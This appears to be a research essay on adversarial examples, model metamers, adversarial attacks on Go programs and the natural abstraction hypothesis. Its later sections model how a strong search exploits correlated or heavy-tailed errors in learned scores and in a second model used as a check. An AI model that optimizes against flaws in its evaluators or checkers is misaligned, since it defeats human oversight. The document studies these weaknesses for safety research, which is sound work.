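In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to measure the mismatch between human and model concepts. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all the images the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. The manifold for "cat" contains most photographs of cats, but it may also contain images that look like television static.

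They sampled each manifold as follows:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Change the pixels by gradient ascent to raise the probability of the class, keeping every value within the valid range.
3. Stop when the network's confidence passes 90%, and keep the image.
4. Repeat with new noise, up to about a million times.

They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupied. Their main measure was the participation ratio,

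$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 3. If the variance in one of those three directions falls to a tenth of the others', $d$ drops to 2.2, because that direction now contributes little. For the human concept, they applied the same formula to real photographs of the class.

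| Network | Pixel values per image | Dimensions of the network's manifold | Dimensions of the photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 3,060 | About 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | About 250 | About 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | Over 130,000 | About 20 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 150,528 | Over 135,000 | About 20 |

CLIP does not output class confidences, so Salvatore and colleagues used images whose cosine similarity to a caption, such as "a photo of a bedroom", was at least 0.6. Real photographs typically reach only about 0.3 with a simple caption. The sampled images looked like noise, yet CLIP scored them as better matches than real photographs. The manifold of images matching a caption of random letters had about the same dimension as the manifolds for meaningful captions.

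### Why extra dimensions bring every class close

A simplified version of their geometric argument shows why this matters. Take a random image with $D$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and a class whose manifold is flat, sits at a random position and extends freely in $d$ directions. To reach the manifold, the image doesn't have to move in any of those $d$ directions, only in the other $D-d$. Two random values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so the average squared distance to the manifold is

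$$\frac{D-d}{6}.$$

For CIFAR-10, $D$ is 3,072. The last column below spreads the change evenly over all pixel values and converts it to the usual 0-to-255 scale.

| Dimensions of the manifold | Squared distance | Typical change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 509 | 104 |
| 250 | 470 | 100 |
| 3,060 | 2 | 6.5 |

When a class's manifold has 3,060 dimensions, the change needed to move an image onto it is smaller than the standard attack budget of 8. In the standard network, all ten classes have manifolds of about this dimension, so almost every image is close to almost every class.

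Real manifolds don't extend freely in every direction. When Salvatore and colleagues simulated narrower manifolds, the squared distance still fell from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rose. In trained networks, the measured distance from random noise fell from about 600 to nearly zero, and distances from real photographs were slightly shorter.

The calculation works less well for robust networks. It implies that an attacker would have to change each pixel value by about 100 to reach a manifold of 250 dimensions, yet the most robust of these networks still get more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 images wrong when each pixel value can change by at most 8. An attacker only has to push an image across the nearest class boundary, which is much easier than making the network 90% confident in another class. The dimension of the manifolds therefore can't fully explain the errors that remain after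 adversarial training.

### Does the gap narrow as networks improve?

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, higher robust accuracy went with lower-dimensional manifolds, and a set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend. But moderate robustness didn't lower the dimension much. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the manifolds still had 1,397 to 3,016 dimensions, depending on the class. In one with 71%, the manifolds for deer, dogs and horses had only 80 to 140 dimensions, and samples from them looked like the right animals. Most samples from the other classes still looked like noise. Even in the robust networks, the main directions of variation matched those of real photographs little better than chance.

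There are three reasons to treat the exact dimensions with caution. First, random noise has a participation ratio close to 3,072. If a network classifies some image very close to each noise image as a "cat", samples that start from noise barely move and keep roughly the noise's dimension. Dimension and distance are therefore partly measurements of the same thing, so the correlation between them is weaker evidence for the geometric explanation than it seems.

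Second, 90% confidence is a stricter threshold for robust networks. They are typically only 60–70% confident about test images they classify correctly, whereas standard networks are often at least 95% confident. This difference could explain some of the drop in dimension. Third, the human side of the comparison uses only photographs, but people also recognize cats in drawings and in grainy or tinted pictures, so the full human concept must be broader than the photographs suggest. A large gap would surely remain, though, because people don't see cats in static.

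The study doesn't compare different sizes of the same network, so it can't show whether scale narrows the gap. CLIP learned from far more images than ResNet-50 did, and its manifolds still filled nearly all of the image space, which suggests that more ordinary data isn't enough.

*Adversarial Alignment* (2023) found that as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, fooling them took somewhat larger changes, but those changes had less to do with the features people use to recognize objects. Training networks to rely on the same features as people made the changes needed to fool them both larger and more closely related to those features.

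### Images that only a model treats as alike

A network can also fail in the opposite way, by treating two inputs as the same when a person wouldn't. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, using images like those Nanda and colleagues used to measure shared invariance. They started each image as noise and adjusted it until the network's activations at a chosen layer matched its activations for a real photograph. They call such an image a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that look identical to people.

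Volunteers then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could recognize most of those made from early layers, but did little better than chance on those from the last layers, though the network still classified these correctly. This happened with all ten standard image networks, including five trained on larger datasets. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did speech networks, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

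Other networks usually couldn't recognize these images either. For example, they did poorly on metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet50. Across 219 layers of various image networks, the metamers that other networks recognized best were also the ones that people recognized best. Much of the mismatch between networks and people is therefore specific to each network.

Adversarial training made metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognize, although never as easy as real photographs. This fits the earlier finding that inverted images from robust networks look more like their targets. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and how recognizable the metamers were was 0.31 and not statistically significant. In another comparison, two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognized one version's metamers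 much more often.

This is because the two tests detect opposite mistakes, and a network could avoid one without avoiding the other. A robust network gives the same answer when an image changes in ways that people ignore. To pass the metamer test, the network must also respond to the changes that people notice.

Each person may have metamers that look meaningless to everyone else. Nobody can check, because making them would require detailed access to a person's brain. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture made the networks' metamers much less idiosyncratic, so recognition doesn't seem to require this idiosyncrasy.

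The search method used to find metamers may also favor strange images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched without gradients for images that differed greatly from the original but produced a similar response. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognized these images far more often than metamers, even though the metamers were closer to the originals. Metamers show that a network treats some meaningless images as equivalent to a photograph, but not that most of the images it treats this way are meaningless.

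*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) bears most directly on whether models share human concepts. It optimized an image to match a photograph's activations in several networks at once, switching between networks every few steps. Late-layer metamers from a single network remained unrecognizable, but those matched across several convolutional networks could look natural. The features these networks share therefore seem closer to the human concept than the features of any single network. But the shared features also include non-robust ones that humans don't use, which let attacks transfer between networks.

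### Attacks that look meaningful to people

If a network had learned human concepts, an attacker could make it see a dog only by making the image look more like a dog. Fort and Lakshminarayanan turn this around and propose that a model will be robust if attacks on it usually look meaningful to people. They built a classifier to test the idea, using three changes to an ordinary network:

- The network receives four versions of each image at once, from 32 pixels across down to 4, with random noise and small shifts. This loosely imitates the way human eyes move.
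- Several layers each make a prediction. An attack that makes the last layer answer "car" usually leaves the middle layers still answering "dog".
- A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. After rescaling the scores, it takes the third-highest score for each class instead of the average, so one badly fooled layer can't decide the result.

Without adversarial training, their best version reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. An unlimited attack that started from a blank image produced a recognizable picture of the target class.

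Most of this robustness disappeared under a better attack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the classifier with the released code. The 72% version combined several classifiers and wasn't publicly available, so they started from 62% on CIFAR-10. They then added improvements to the attack one at a time, keeping the budget at 8/255.

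| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack built on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

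CrossMax and the random noise had been masking the gradients. Zhang and colleagues also ran the original evaluation on a modified classifier that they knew had an adversarial example near every image. The evaluation found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the original claims. The new figures come from 100 test images and vary by a few points between runs, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

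An earlier version of their paper also had a bug. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the changes could reach 160/255, or 20 times the limit. The figures in the table are from the corrected version.

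Fort also points out that attacks within the proper limit often look meaningful, and suggests that researchers reconsider how they measure robustness. If an attack has turned a cat into a dog, "dog" is no longer a mistake. Zhang and colleagues found some changes like this, but others looked like noise, and the team didn't ask people to label the results. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, only about 7% of attacked images no longer showed the original object. Unless the rate is many times higher here, such images can't explain why the classifier fails on almost 90% of CIFAR-10.

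Attacks on robust models often look meaningful, but this classifier shows that a model with meaningful-looking attacks isn't necessarily robust. Most of its answers were easy to change, even though its gradients partly reflected what cats and dogs look like to people.

### Go programs and encircled groups

People can always argue about the correct label for a photograph. The board game Go avoids this problem because its rules determine exactly when a group of stones is captured, regardless of anyone's opinion. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an opposing group by filling the last empty point next to it.

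*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, with about 14% as much training compute as KataGo used. The adversary leads KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary loses to amateurs.

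KataGo searches possible continuations before each move, and "visits" measure how much it searches. The adversary won every game against KataGo without search and 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than any human. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More search made KataGo harder to beat but didn't correct the underlying mistake.

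Other strong programs had the same weakness. The adversary, trained only against KataGo, won just 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But a human expert who studied its games learned the strategy and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero without a computer's help. Other players have since used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The original adversary's low win rates therefore greatly understated the shared weakness. These programs, trained separately but by similar methods, seem to have converged on the same wrong judgment about rings.

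KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One was nine rounds of training in which KataGo and an adversary took turns adapting to each other. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won.

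| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
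| After nine rounds | Ring, same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. All the other attacks are variations on the ring. The differences between them are subtle to a person and make them no harder to defend against, but training KataGo on one variation didn't protect it well from the next.

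The defences did make attacks harder, as the drop from 81% to 4% shows. But that adversary used less than 5% of the defended program's training compute. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work.

Researchers only partly understand what goes wrong inside these programs. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. This suggests that the mistake arises in those channels, but it doesn't show what the network is computing.

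KataGo's developer suggested that convolutional networks learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. For example, the network might count a group's empty neighbouring points by passing totals from stone to stone. This would work for a line of stones, but in a ring the totals could go all the way round and include the same points twice. Large rings are rare in normal games, so such a shortcut would almost always give the right answer, which is why the case matters for natural abstractions. Nobody has confirmed that KataGo works this way.

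The vision transformer's losses show that convolution isn't necessary for the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program learns only from games against itself. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) found some evidence in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that self-play isn't the whole explanation either. They trained two networks on a million human games and tested them on 24 recorded games by Wang and colleagues' adversary. The attack had a 70% chance of working on the purely convolutional network and a 24% chance on the one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. The mixed design may therefore help, but they didn't train a new adversary against it, which is the test the other defences failed.

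## What does the gap imply for natural abstractions under optimization?

The gap between convergence and robustness is evidence against one version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, under which a model that seems to have learned a human concept must have learned exactly that concept. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that different learners pick up many of the same concepts. The two claims are easy to confuse because Wentworth has argued for both.

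### Which claim predicts robustness?

In a summary on the website of the Topos Institute, a mathematics research institute, Wentworth says only that different minds converge on "approximately" the same concepts. Two concepts could match on nearly everything people normally encounter and still differ on the unusual cases that an optimizer searches for.

In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth makes the stronger claim that the space of natural abstractions is roughly discrete. A mind may or may not have the concept of a tree, but no other natural abstraction lies arbitrarily close to "tree". Needs and surroundings affect which concepts a mind picks up, but not which concepts are available. For example, people on a tropical island may have no concept of snow. Wentworth's main evidence is that people can work out what a word means from a few examples, which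 would be impossible if they had to choose from an enormous number of almost identical meanings.

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, list these as separate claims and use a gear to show the difference. One learner might track the gear's rotational velocity $\omega$ and its temperature $T$. Another might track only the mixture $a\omega+bT$, and varying $a$ and $b$ gives a continuous family of concepts. The discreteness claim is that learners settle on velocity and temperature and ignore the mixtures. Chan and colleagues note that some ambiguity is bound to remain, but on this view it is too small for neighbouring concepts to blend into each other.

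Only discreteness directly predicts resistance to optimization. If no other concept lies close to "cat", then a model that agrees with people about ordinary photographs must have our concept, and an attacker has no difference to exploit. If near-copies exist, agreement on ordinary photographs proves much less. Suppose people judge how cat-like an image is by a quantity $x_1$, while a model uses $x_1+x_2$, where $x_2$ is independent of $x_1$. Across ordinary photographs, $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 1 and $x_2$ of only 0.01, so the two scores have a correlation of 0.99995. But if a search can push $x_2$ up to 10 without changing $x_1$, it will find images that the model scores as more cat-like than any cat.

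One commenter on Wentworth's post doubted that concepts are discrete, giving the example of compressing a picture of a dog to 100 colours. The best palette changes slightly with how one measures colour error, and concepts might likewise vary continuously with a learner's values, training and senses. Wentworth replied that clustering methods also give slightly different results. But they still find the same six clusters, or merge them into three or two, with no continuum in between.

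That seems a good answer where learners differ only about borderline cases. Two methods that draw the line between cats and dogs in slightly different places will disagree about a few animals that are hard to classify anyway. But in an adversarial example, a person sees an obvious cat and the model is confident that it's a toaster. This looks more like the effect of an $x_2$ that hardly varies in ordinary data.

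No theorem yet shows that natural abstractions are discrete. Chan and colleagues point out that the mathematics available in 2023 defined all the redundant information in a system at once, without dividing it into separate concepts. Wentworth and Lorell later showed when one agent's variable must determine another's, but this doesn't guarantee robustness, for two reasons.

The first is that one variable can determine another even when calculating it is infeasible in practice. Chan and colleagues give the example of a cryptographic function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, even though its output contains all the information in its input. Two models could therefore contain the same information about cats and use it very differently. The second is that the approximate version of the theorem measures error as an average over the agents' probability distribution. An input that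 almost never occurs adds almost nothing to that average, however badly the two concepts disagree about it.

The redundancy condition requires that a learner can recover the concept from any one part of the system. Wentworth and Lorell expect that systems which can't depend on any single input will track such concepts. Redundancy protects a learner from large changes to a few parts, provided it combines the parts sensibly, but not from small, coordinated changes to all of them. For example, suppose 100 thermometers measure the temperature of a gas and an attacker makes one of them read 1,000 degrees too high. The average reading rises by 10 degrees, but the median barely moves. A standard attack on an image, however, changes almost every pixel value slightly, so it leaves no part unchanged.

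### Do the Go failures count against discreteness?

KataGo's trouble with rings of stones seems to come from learning a close approximation of a concept. Go players call the empty points next to a group its liberties, and KataGo's developer suspects that the program counts some of a ring's liberties more than once. A programmer could correct this by having the algorithm track which stones it had already visited, but that takes slightly more memory. In normal play, the approximation is almost indistinguishable from the correct concept.

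If this account is right, a very strong learner settled on a concept close to the natural one but distinct from it, which discreteness was supposed to rule out. The example is awkward for the hypothesis because the rules of Go define the correct concept unambiguously. Calling a concept natural would also be odd if a corrupted version is just as easy to learn.

KataGo was already far stronger than any human in ordinary games, yet it had not learned to handle rings. Scientific American quotes its developer, David Wu, as calling strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that KataGo wasn't capable enough, and a better program may well learn to handle rings. Even so, a program can become very strong in ordinary games well before it learns the right concept.

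KataGo may also have had too little experience of rings, much as the islanders had none of snow. *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* includes an estimate that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. This explanation preserves discreteness but makes it less useful. Islanders who see snow for the first time can tell that it is new, but KataGo gave confident answers about rings, and nobody could have learned from its ordinary games that those answers were wrong.

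A third reply is that Go is a poor test, because the theory is about systems like a gas, where most details have no effect far away, while a single stone can decide a Go game. That is a fair point about Go, but the hypothesis is meant to cover everyday objects such as cats and dogs, and image classifiers have a similar problem with those.

The most promising reply is that KataGo had almost learned the natural concept and would have learned it fully if trained for robustness. Adversarial training does make image models' mistakes look more meaningful to people. But if learners reach human concepts only with special training, the structure of the world isn't enough to produce them.

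### The Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, develops this idea using an analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because they all had to move quickly and efficiently through water. The similarity also depends on all three having a backbone. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same water without one, and they look nothing like sharks.

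The post proposes that concepts converge in the same way. Learners arrive at similar concepts when they face similar data and pressures, especially the pressure to compress what they observe. An apple has around $10^{25}$ microscopic degrees of freedom, so any learner gains a lot by treating it as one object with a position and a momentum. Some pressures and regularities are common to every learner in our universe, while others depend on a learner's size, senses or exposure to human language. On this view, aliens would probably share our concept of a solid object, but would be more likely to share our concept of a promise if they had studied human data.

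This claim is weaker than the natural abstraction hypothesis and explains most of the same evidence. Two models may agree because they have both found a summary that reflects the structure of the world, or because their training was similar. In the second case, the agreement could break down when the architecture, the objective or the optimization pressure changes.

The post's main example is the multi-resolution image classifier, whose attacks tend to look meaningful to people. The post concludes that human-like visual concepts depend on an architecture that treats an image consistently at different scales. The example is weak evidence for this, because a better attack removed most of the classifier's robustness. The architecture changed what the attacks looked like, but it didn't produce a concept that survived optimization.

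Robust networks provide better support for the hypothesis. Networks trained with different versions of adversarial training had similar accuracy but were insensitive to different changes in an image. The Go results fit the hypothesis less well, because switching to a vision transformer didn't remove the weakness, although the new network still learned from self-play.

Commenters on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* question whether its distinction is as clear as it seems. One argues that the important pressures are to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, and that these are nearly universal because any capable learner faces them, whatever its architecture or senses. Another argues that the convergent evolution of wings and the physics of flight are aspects of the same phenomenon. Wings wouldn't have evolved repeatedly if the physics didn't favour them, so convergence is itself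 evidence about the world.

These replies make a good case that much convergence has causes outside the learners. They are less convincing about robustness, because universal pressures can favour a near-copy of an abstraction over the abstraction itself. Suppose large rings matter in 0.1% of KataGo's training games. Even if KataGo lost all of those games because of its shortcut, learning the correct count would raise its win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. If using the same capacity for ordinary positions could raise its win rate by more, the pressures to predict well and save resources would both favour the shortcut. Non-robust features are similar, because dropping them usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

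Another dispute is about what makes things similar. Colours that form a tight cluster when described by their red, green and blue values may be spread out when described by hue, saturation and lightness. A natural cluster therefore seems to require a natural way of describing things. One defender replied that information theory avoids the problem, since points drawn from two overlapping sources still come from two sources after any smooth, reversible distortion. But using the theory still requires dividing the world into parts first. Chan and colleagues consider two particles that are always on the same side of a line. Their positions share information, because each one reveals which side the other is on. If we instead describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, that redundancy can disappear. Wentworth's side can answer that physics is local, so some ways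 of dividing up the world are much more sensible than others. That is plausible for gases and gears, but less obviously so for concepts such as justice.

The post's main concern is moral concepts. Some people think Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model from 2024, learned a fairly general concept of goodness. If that concept is natural, a more powerful system could probably rely on it safely. If it is only convergent, it might match ours in almost every situation anyone has tried and still fail when a system optimizes hard for it. The post leaves open which is true. The critic who stressed universal pressures also guesses that goodness, as humans understand it, isn't a natural abstraction, so the critic and the author may not disagree much about moral concepts.

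### Four explanations of the gap

There are at least four explanations for why models agree so well on ordinary inputs but fail so easily on optimized ones. They have different implications for natural abstractions, and most make testable predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What it would mean for natural abstractions |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is sound, but the readout is fragile | A better readout makes the same representation robust | Models have the concept, and we need to read it properly |
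| Models share predictive non-robust features | Attacks transfer, and more ordinary data doesn't stop them | Models converge on patterns that people don't use |
| Only coarse structure has converged | Attacks use details that differ between models, so they transfer poorly | Broad categories may be natural, but models fill in the details differently |
| Convergence is unfinished | Robustness rises steadily with ordinary scaling | The hypothesis may hold for future models |

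The readout explanation is the most encouraging, but it fits the vision results poorly. Small attacks can greatly change DINOv2's representation, so the damage happens before any readout. The middle layers of an attacked network often still favour the right answer, but combining several layers didn't produce a robust classifier. New readouts increased agreement between robust networks but didn't make them more robust. Poor readouts seem to explain some of the disagreement between models but not much of their fragility.

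Shared non-robust features are the explanation with the best experimental support, which comes from the networks that learned from mislabelled images. If they were the only cause, attacks should transfer widely between models trained on similar data, but some, like Nakkiran's, work on only one model.

The idea that only coarse structure has converged fits comparisons between vision and language models. It fits less well for models of the same kind, which agree on much finer distinctions and are still fragile. A modified version, in which models have converged only along the directions in which ordinary inputs vary, may work better. Similarity scores can detect agreement only along those directions, so two models could match closely in all of them and still differ in directions like $x_2$. This would also explain why many of the strange images that one network recognizes are not recognized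 by another.

Unfinished convergence is the hardest explanation to rule out, because its supporters can always ask for a larger model. But undefended vision models of all sizes have almost no accuracy at normal attack budgets, so there is little sign that robustness rises steadily with size. In the toy example with 10,000 weak features, the most accurate classifier was fragile, so getting closer to it wouldn't have improved robustness. The explanation is more plausible if "scale" includes adversarial training, as it did in Christiano's 2018 guess, but then it gives no reason to expect robustness from ordinary training.

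The second and third explanations make opposite predictions about transfer. To distinguish them, one could train undefended models of several sizes on the same data and measure their similarity, their resistance to white-box attacks and how well attacks transfer between them. If similarity and transfer rose together while resistance stayed flat, that would favour shared non-robust features. If similarity rose without transfer, that would suggest the models had converged only where the data constrained them. Fitting new readouts to the same models and attacking those readouts directly would test the first explanation.

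### Searching for the highest score

Agreement between models might still be useful if we could use one to check another. Suppose an AI system searches a million plans for the best one by some standard. The plans' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Two models each estimate the value of every plan, with normally distributed errors of variance 0.25 that don't depend on the true value. The system averages the two estimates and picks the plan with the highest average.

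On average, the best of a million draws from a normal distribution is 4.86 standard deviations above the mean. If the averaged score has error variance $\sigma^2$, its total variance is $1+\sigma^2$, and the error makes up a fraction $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$ of the winner's score. The winning score therefore contains an average error of

$$4.86\times\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}} .$$

If the models' errors are independent, averaging halves the error variance to 0.125, and the winner's score contains 0.57 of error. If the errors are identical, averaging leaves the variance unchanged, and the winner's score contains 1.09 of error. The table includes two other cases.

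| Errors of the two models | Correlation between their scores | Winner's score | Error in the score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 0.25, independent | 0.80 | 5.16 | 0.57 | 4.59 |
| Variance 0.25, identical | 1.00 | 5.44 | 1.09 | 4.35 |
| Variance 0.05, independent | 0.95 | 4.92 | 0.12 | 4.80 |
| Variance 0.25, correlation 0.76 | 0.95 | 5.37 | 0.97 | 4.40 |

The pair that agrees perfectly picks the worst plan. In the last two rows, the models agree equally closely, but the last pair's winning score has about eight times as much error. The first of these two pairs agrees because both models are accurate, and the last because its models make similar mistakes. Telling the pairs apart would require some plans whose true values were known, because comparing the models' scores with each other wouldn't reveal the difference.

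Some evidence suggests that real models' errors are becoming less independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) sorted 130 language models into five bands by performance on multiple-choice tests and compared each model only with those from other developers in its band. The more capable models' mistakes were more similar. The test questions weren't optimized to cause errors, so the result doesn't show how often the same attack would work on two models. But it suggests that a second model may become a less effective check as models improve.

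With normally distributed errors, even the pair with identical errors finds a plan whose true value is 4.35, close to the 4.86 that perfect estimates would give. More search keeps helping, because the true value and the error grow in proportion.

Heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, change this completely. Suppose that, for the models with identical errors, one plan in 10,000 also triggers a flaw that adds 10 to both scores. About 100 of the million plans will trigger it, and the winner will almost certainly be one of them. Its score will be nearly 13, but its true value will average only about 2.2, because the system has in effect chosen from 100 plans instead of a million.

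Rarer flaws are harder to find but do more damage when found. If only one plan in a million triggers the flaw, the search has a 63% chance of including at least one such plan. If it includes exactly one, the search will select that plan, which on average will be no better than a plan picked at random.

The same thing happens with smoother distributions. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ falls roughly as $1/t^3$ when $t$ is large. The chance of an error above 8 is then about one in 500, while the chance of a true value above 8 is less than one in a quadrillion. An extremely high score is therefore almost certainly due to error. As the search continues, the winner's expected true value eventually falls back towards that of an average plan.

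Averaging gives little protection against such flaws even when each model has its own. If each model overrates a different one in 10,000 plans by 10, the average is 5 too high for about 200 of the million plans. One of those plans usually wins, and its true value is about 2.6. Taking the lower of the two scores works much better, because a plan then has to trigger both flaws. If the flaws are independent, the chance that any of the million plans triggers both is about 1%. Taking the lower score doesn't help at all when the models share the same flaws.

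The distribution of errors in learned concepts is unknown, but CLIP gives high scores to some images that look like noise, which is a bad sign. Random search would almost never find such images, but following the gradient finds them easily. A million random candidates are therefore a fairly weak test of a concept, and a system that could optimize its plans directly would test it much harder.

### From small perturbations to open-ended search

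Most of the evidence on robustness concerns small changes to an existing input. Worries about powerful AI systems usually involve a broader search, over plans or states of the world, for whatever scores highest on a learned concept. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* connects the two by arguing that a model for evaluating actions that is almost always right on natural inputs may be unsafe as the target of an enormous search for unnatural ones.

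Wentworth hoped that a precisely specified concept, like a strawberry on a plate, would survive this kind of search. It would then withstand Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide once someone optimizes for it. Even then, the AI system might do terrible things while producing the strawberry. *The Language of Bird*, a fictional conference talk set in 2028, imagines a programming language that captures human concepts accurately. A system told in this language to put a strawberry on a plate does so, but it may kill people in the process unless somebody adds a condition forbidding it.

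A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* questioned whether the concept could be so precise. "Strawberry" might mean a short list of features, such as size, colour and sweetness, and a powerful search could satisfy any such list with something that isn't a strawberry. Or the word might refer to real strawberries, whatever they turn out to be like. People use "tree" this second way. When they discovered that wood is made of cells, they didn't conclude that trees had never existed. The second meaning is harder to exploit, but it partly depends on what we would count as a strawberry after learning more, which a model can't look up.

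Open-ended search also differs from a small perturbation in whether the correct answer is known, which affects how much the existing evidence tells us. An attacker limited to small changes starts from a photograph with a known label, which normally stays correct. A plan that nobody has considered before has no such label. Adversarial training requires both a description of what the attacker may do and correct answers for the attacked inputs. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that neither is available when the "attacker" is a superintelligent system choosing among all possible futures. Asking people for the correct answer in each case would be slow, and people can also be fooled.

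The essay describes an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo that suggests how easily human perception can be changed. They adversarially trained image classifiers, then attacked them by altering images by a distance of up to 30. Two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. The attacks also changed what people saw when they viewed the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect on people. This is an encouraging sign that robust models can closely match human vision, but it also means that human categories can be surprisingly near one another. A strong search might find states of the world that people would approve of at a glance and regret later.

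In one respect, these small-perturbation experiments overstate the problem, because the attacker can set every pixel separately. A robot that moves real objects can't, because physics and the camera limit which images its actions can produce. It could exploit a misleading input only through a plan that produces that input. A system that judges plans by predicting their results with a world model doesn't have this protection if the model can produce unrealistic images or internal states.

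If a concept fails under tiny changes, we have good reason to expect that a broader search will also find failures, provided the search can reach them. We learn much less about the broader search when a concept withstands tiny changes, because that search includes many inputs nowhere near the training data. Tests that aren't limited to tiny changes are more relevant. The search for images that CLIP would accept had no such limit, and in Go, Wang and colleagues' adversary won using only legal moves. Both results suggest that the problem isn't confined to imperceptible noise, although neither involved a system planning in the physical world.

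One possible safeguard is to notice when a search has left the region where a concept works. Another exchange in the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* concerned a circuit designed by simulated evolution, which might exploit conditions where Ohm's law, $V=IR$, fails. Wentworth replied that a good theory of abstraction should make such violations easy to recognize, because an abstraction is a constraint that either holds or doesn't. We can check this for a resistor by measuring voltage and current independently. For a concept such as "helpful", the check would probably be another learned score, which the same search could also exploit.

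Developers can also search less. In the example with a flaw in one plan per million, a search of 1,000 plans has only a 0.1% chance of encountering the flaw, compared with 63% for the full million. Developers could stop after 1,000 plans, have people examine the winner, correct the score and search again. The concept then needs to be robust only in the region that the next round of search can reach. But people need to be able to recognize a bad winner, and the process could require an impractical number of corrections if each one fixes only a single flaw, as happened with successive attacks on KataGo.
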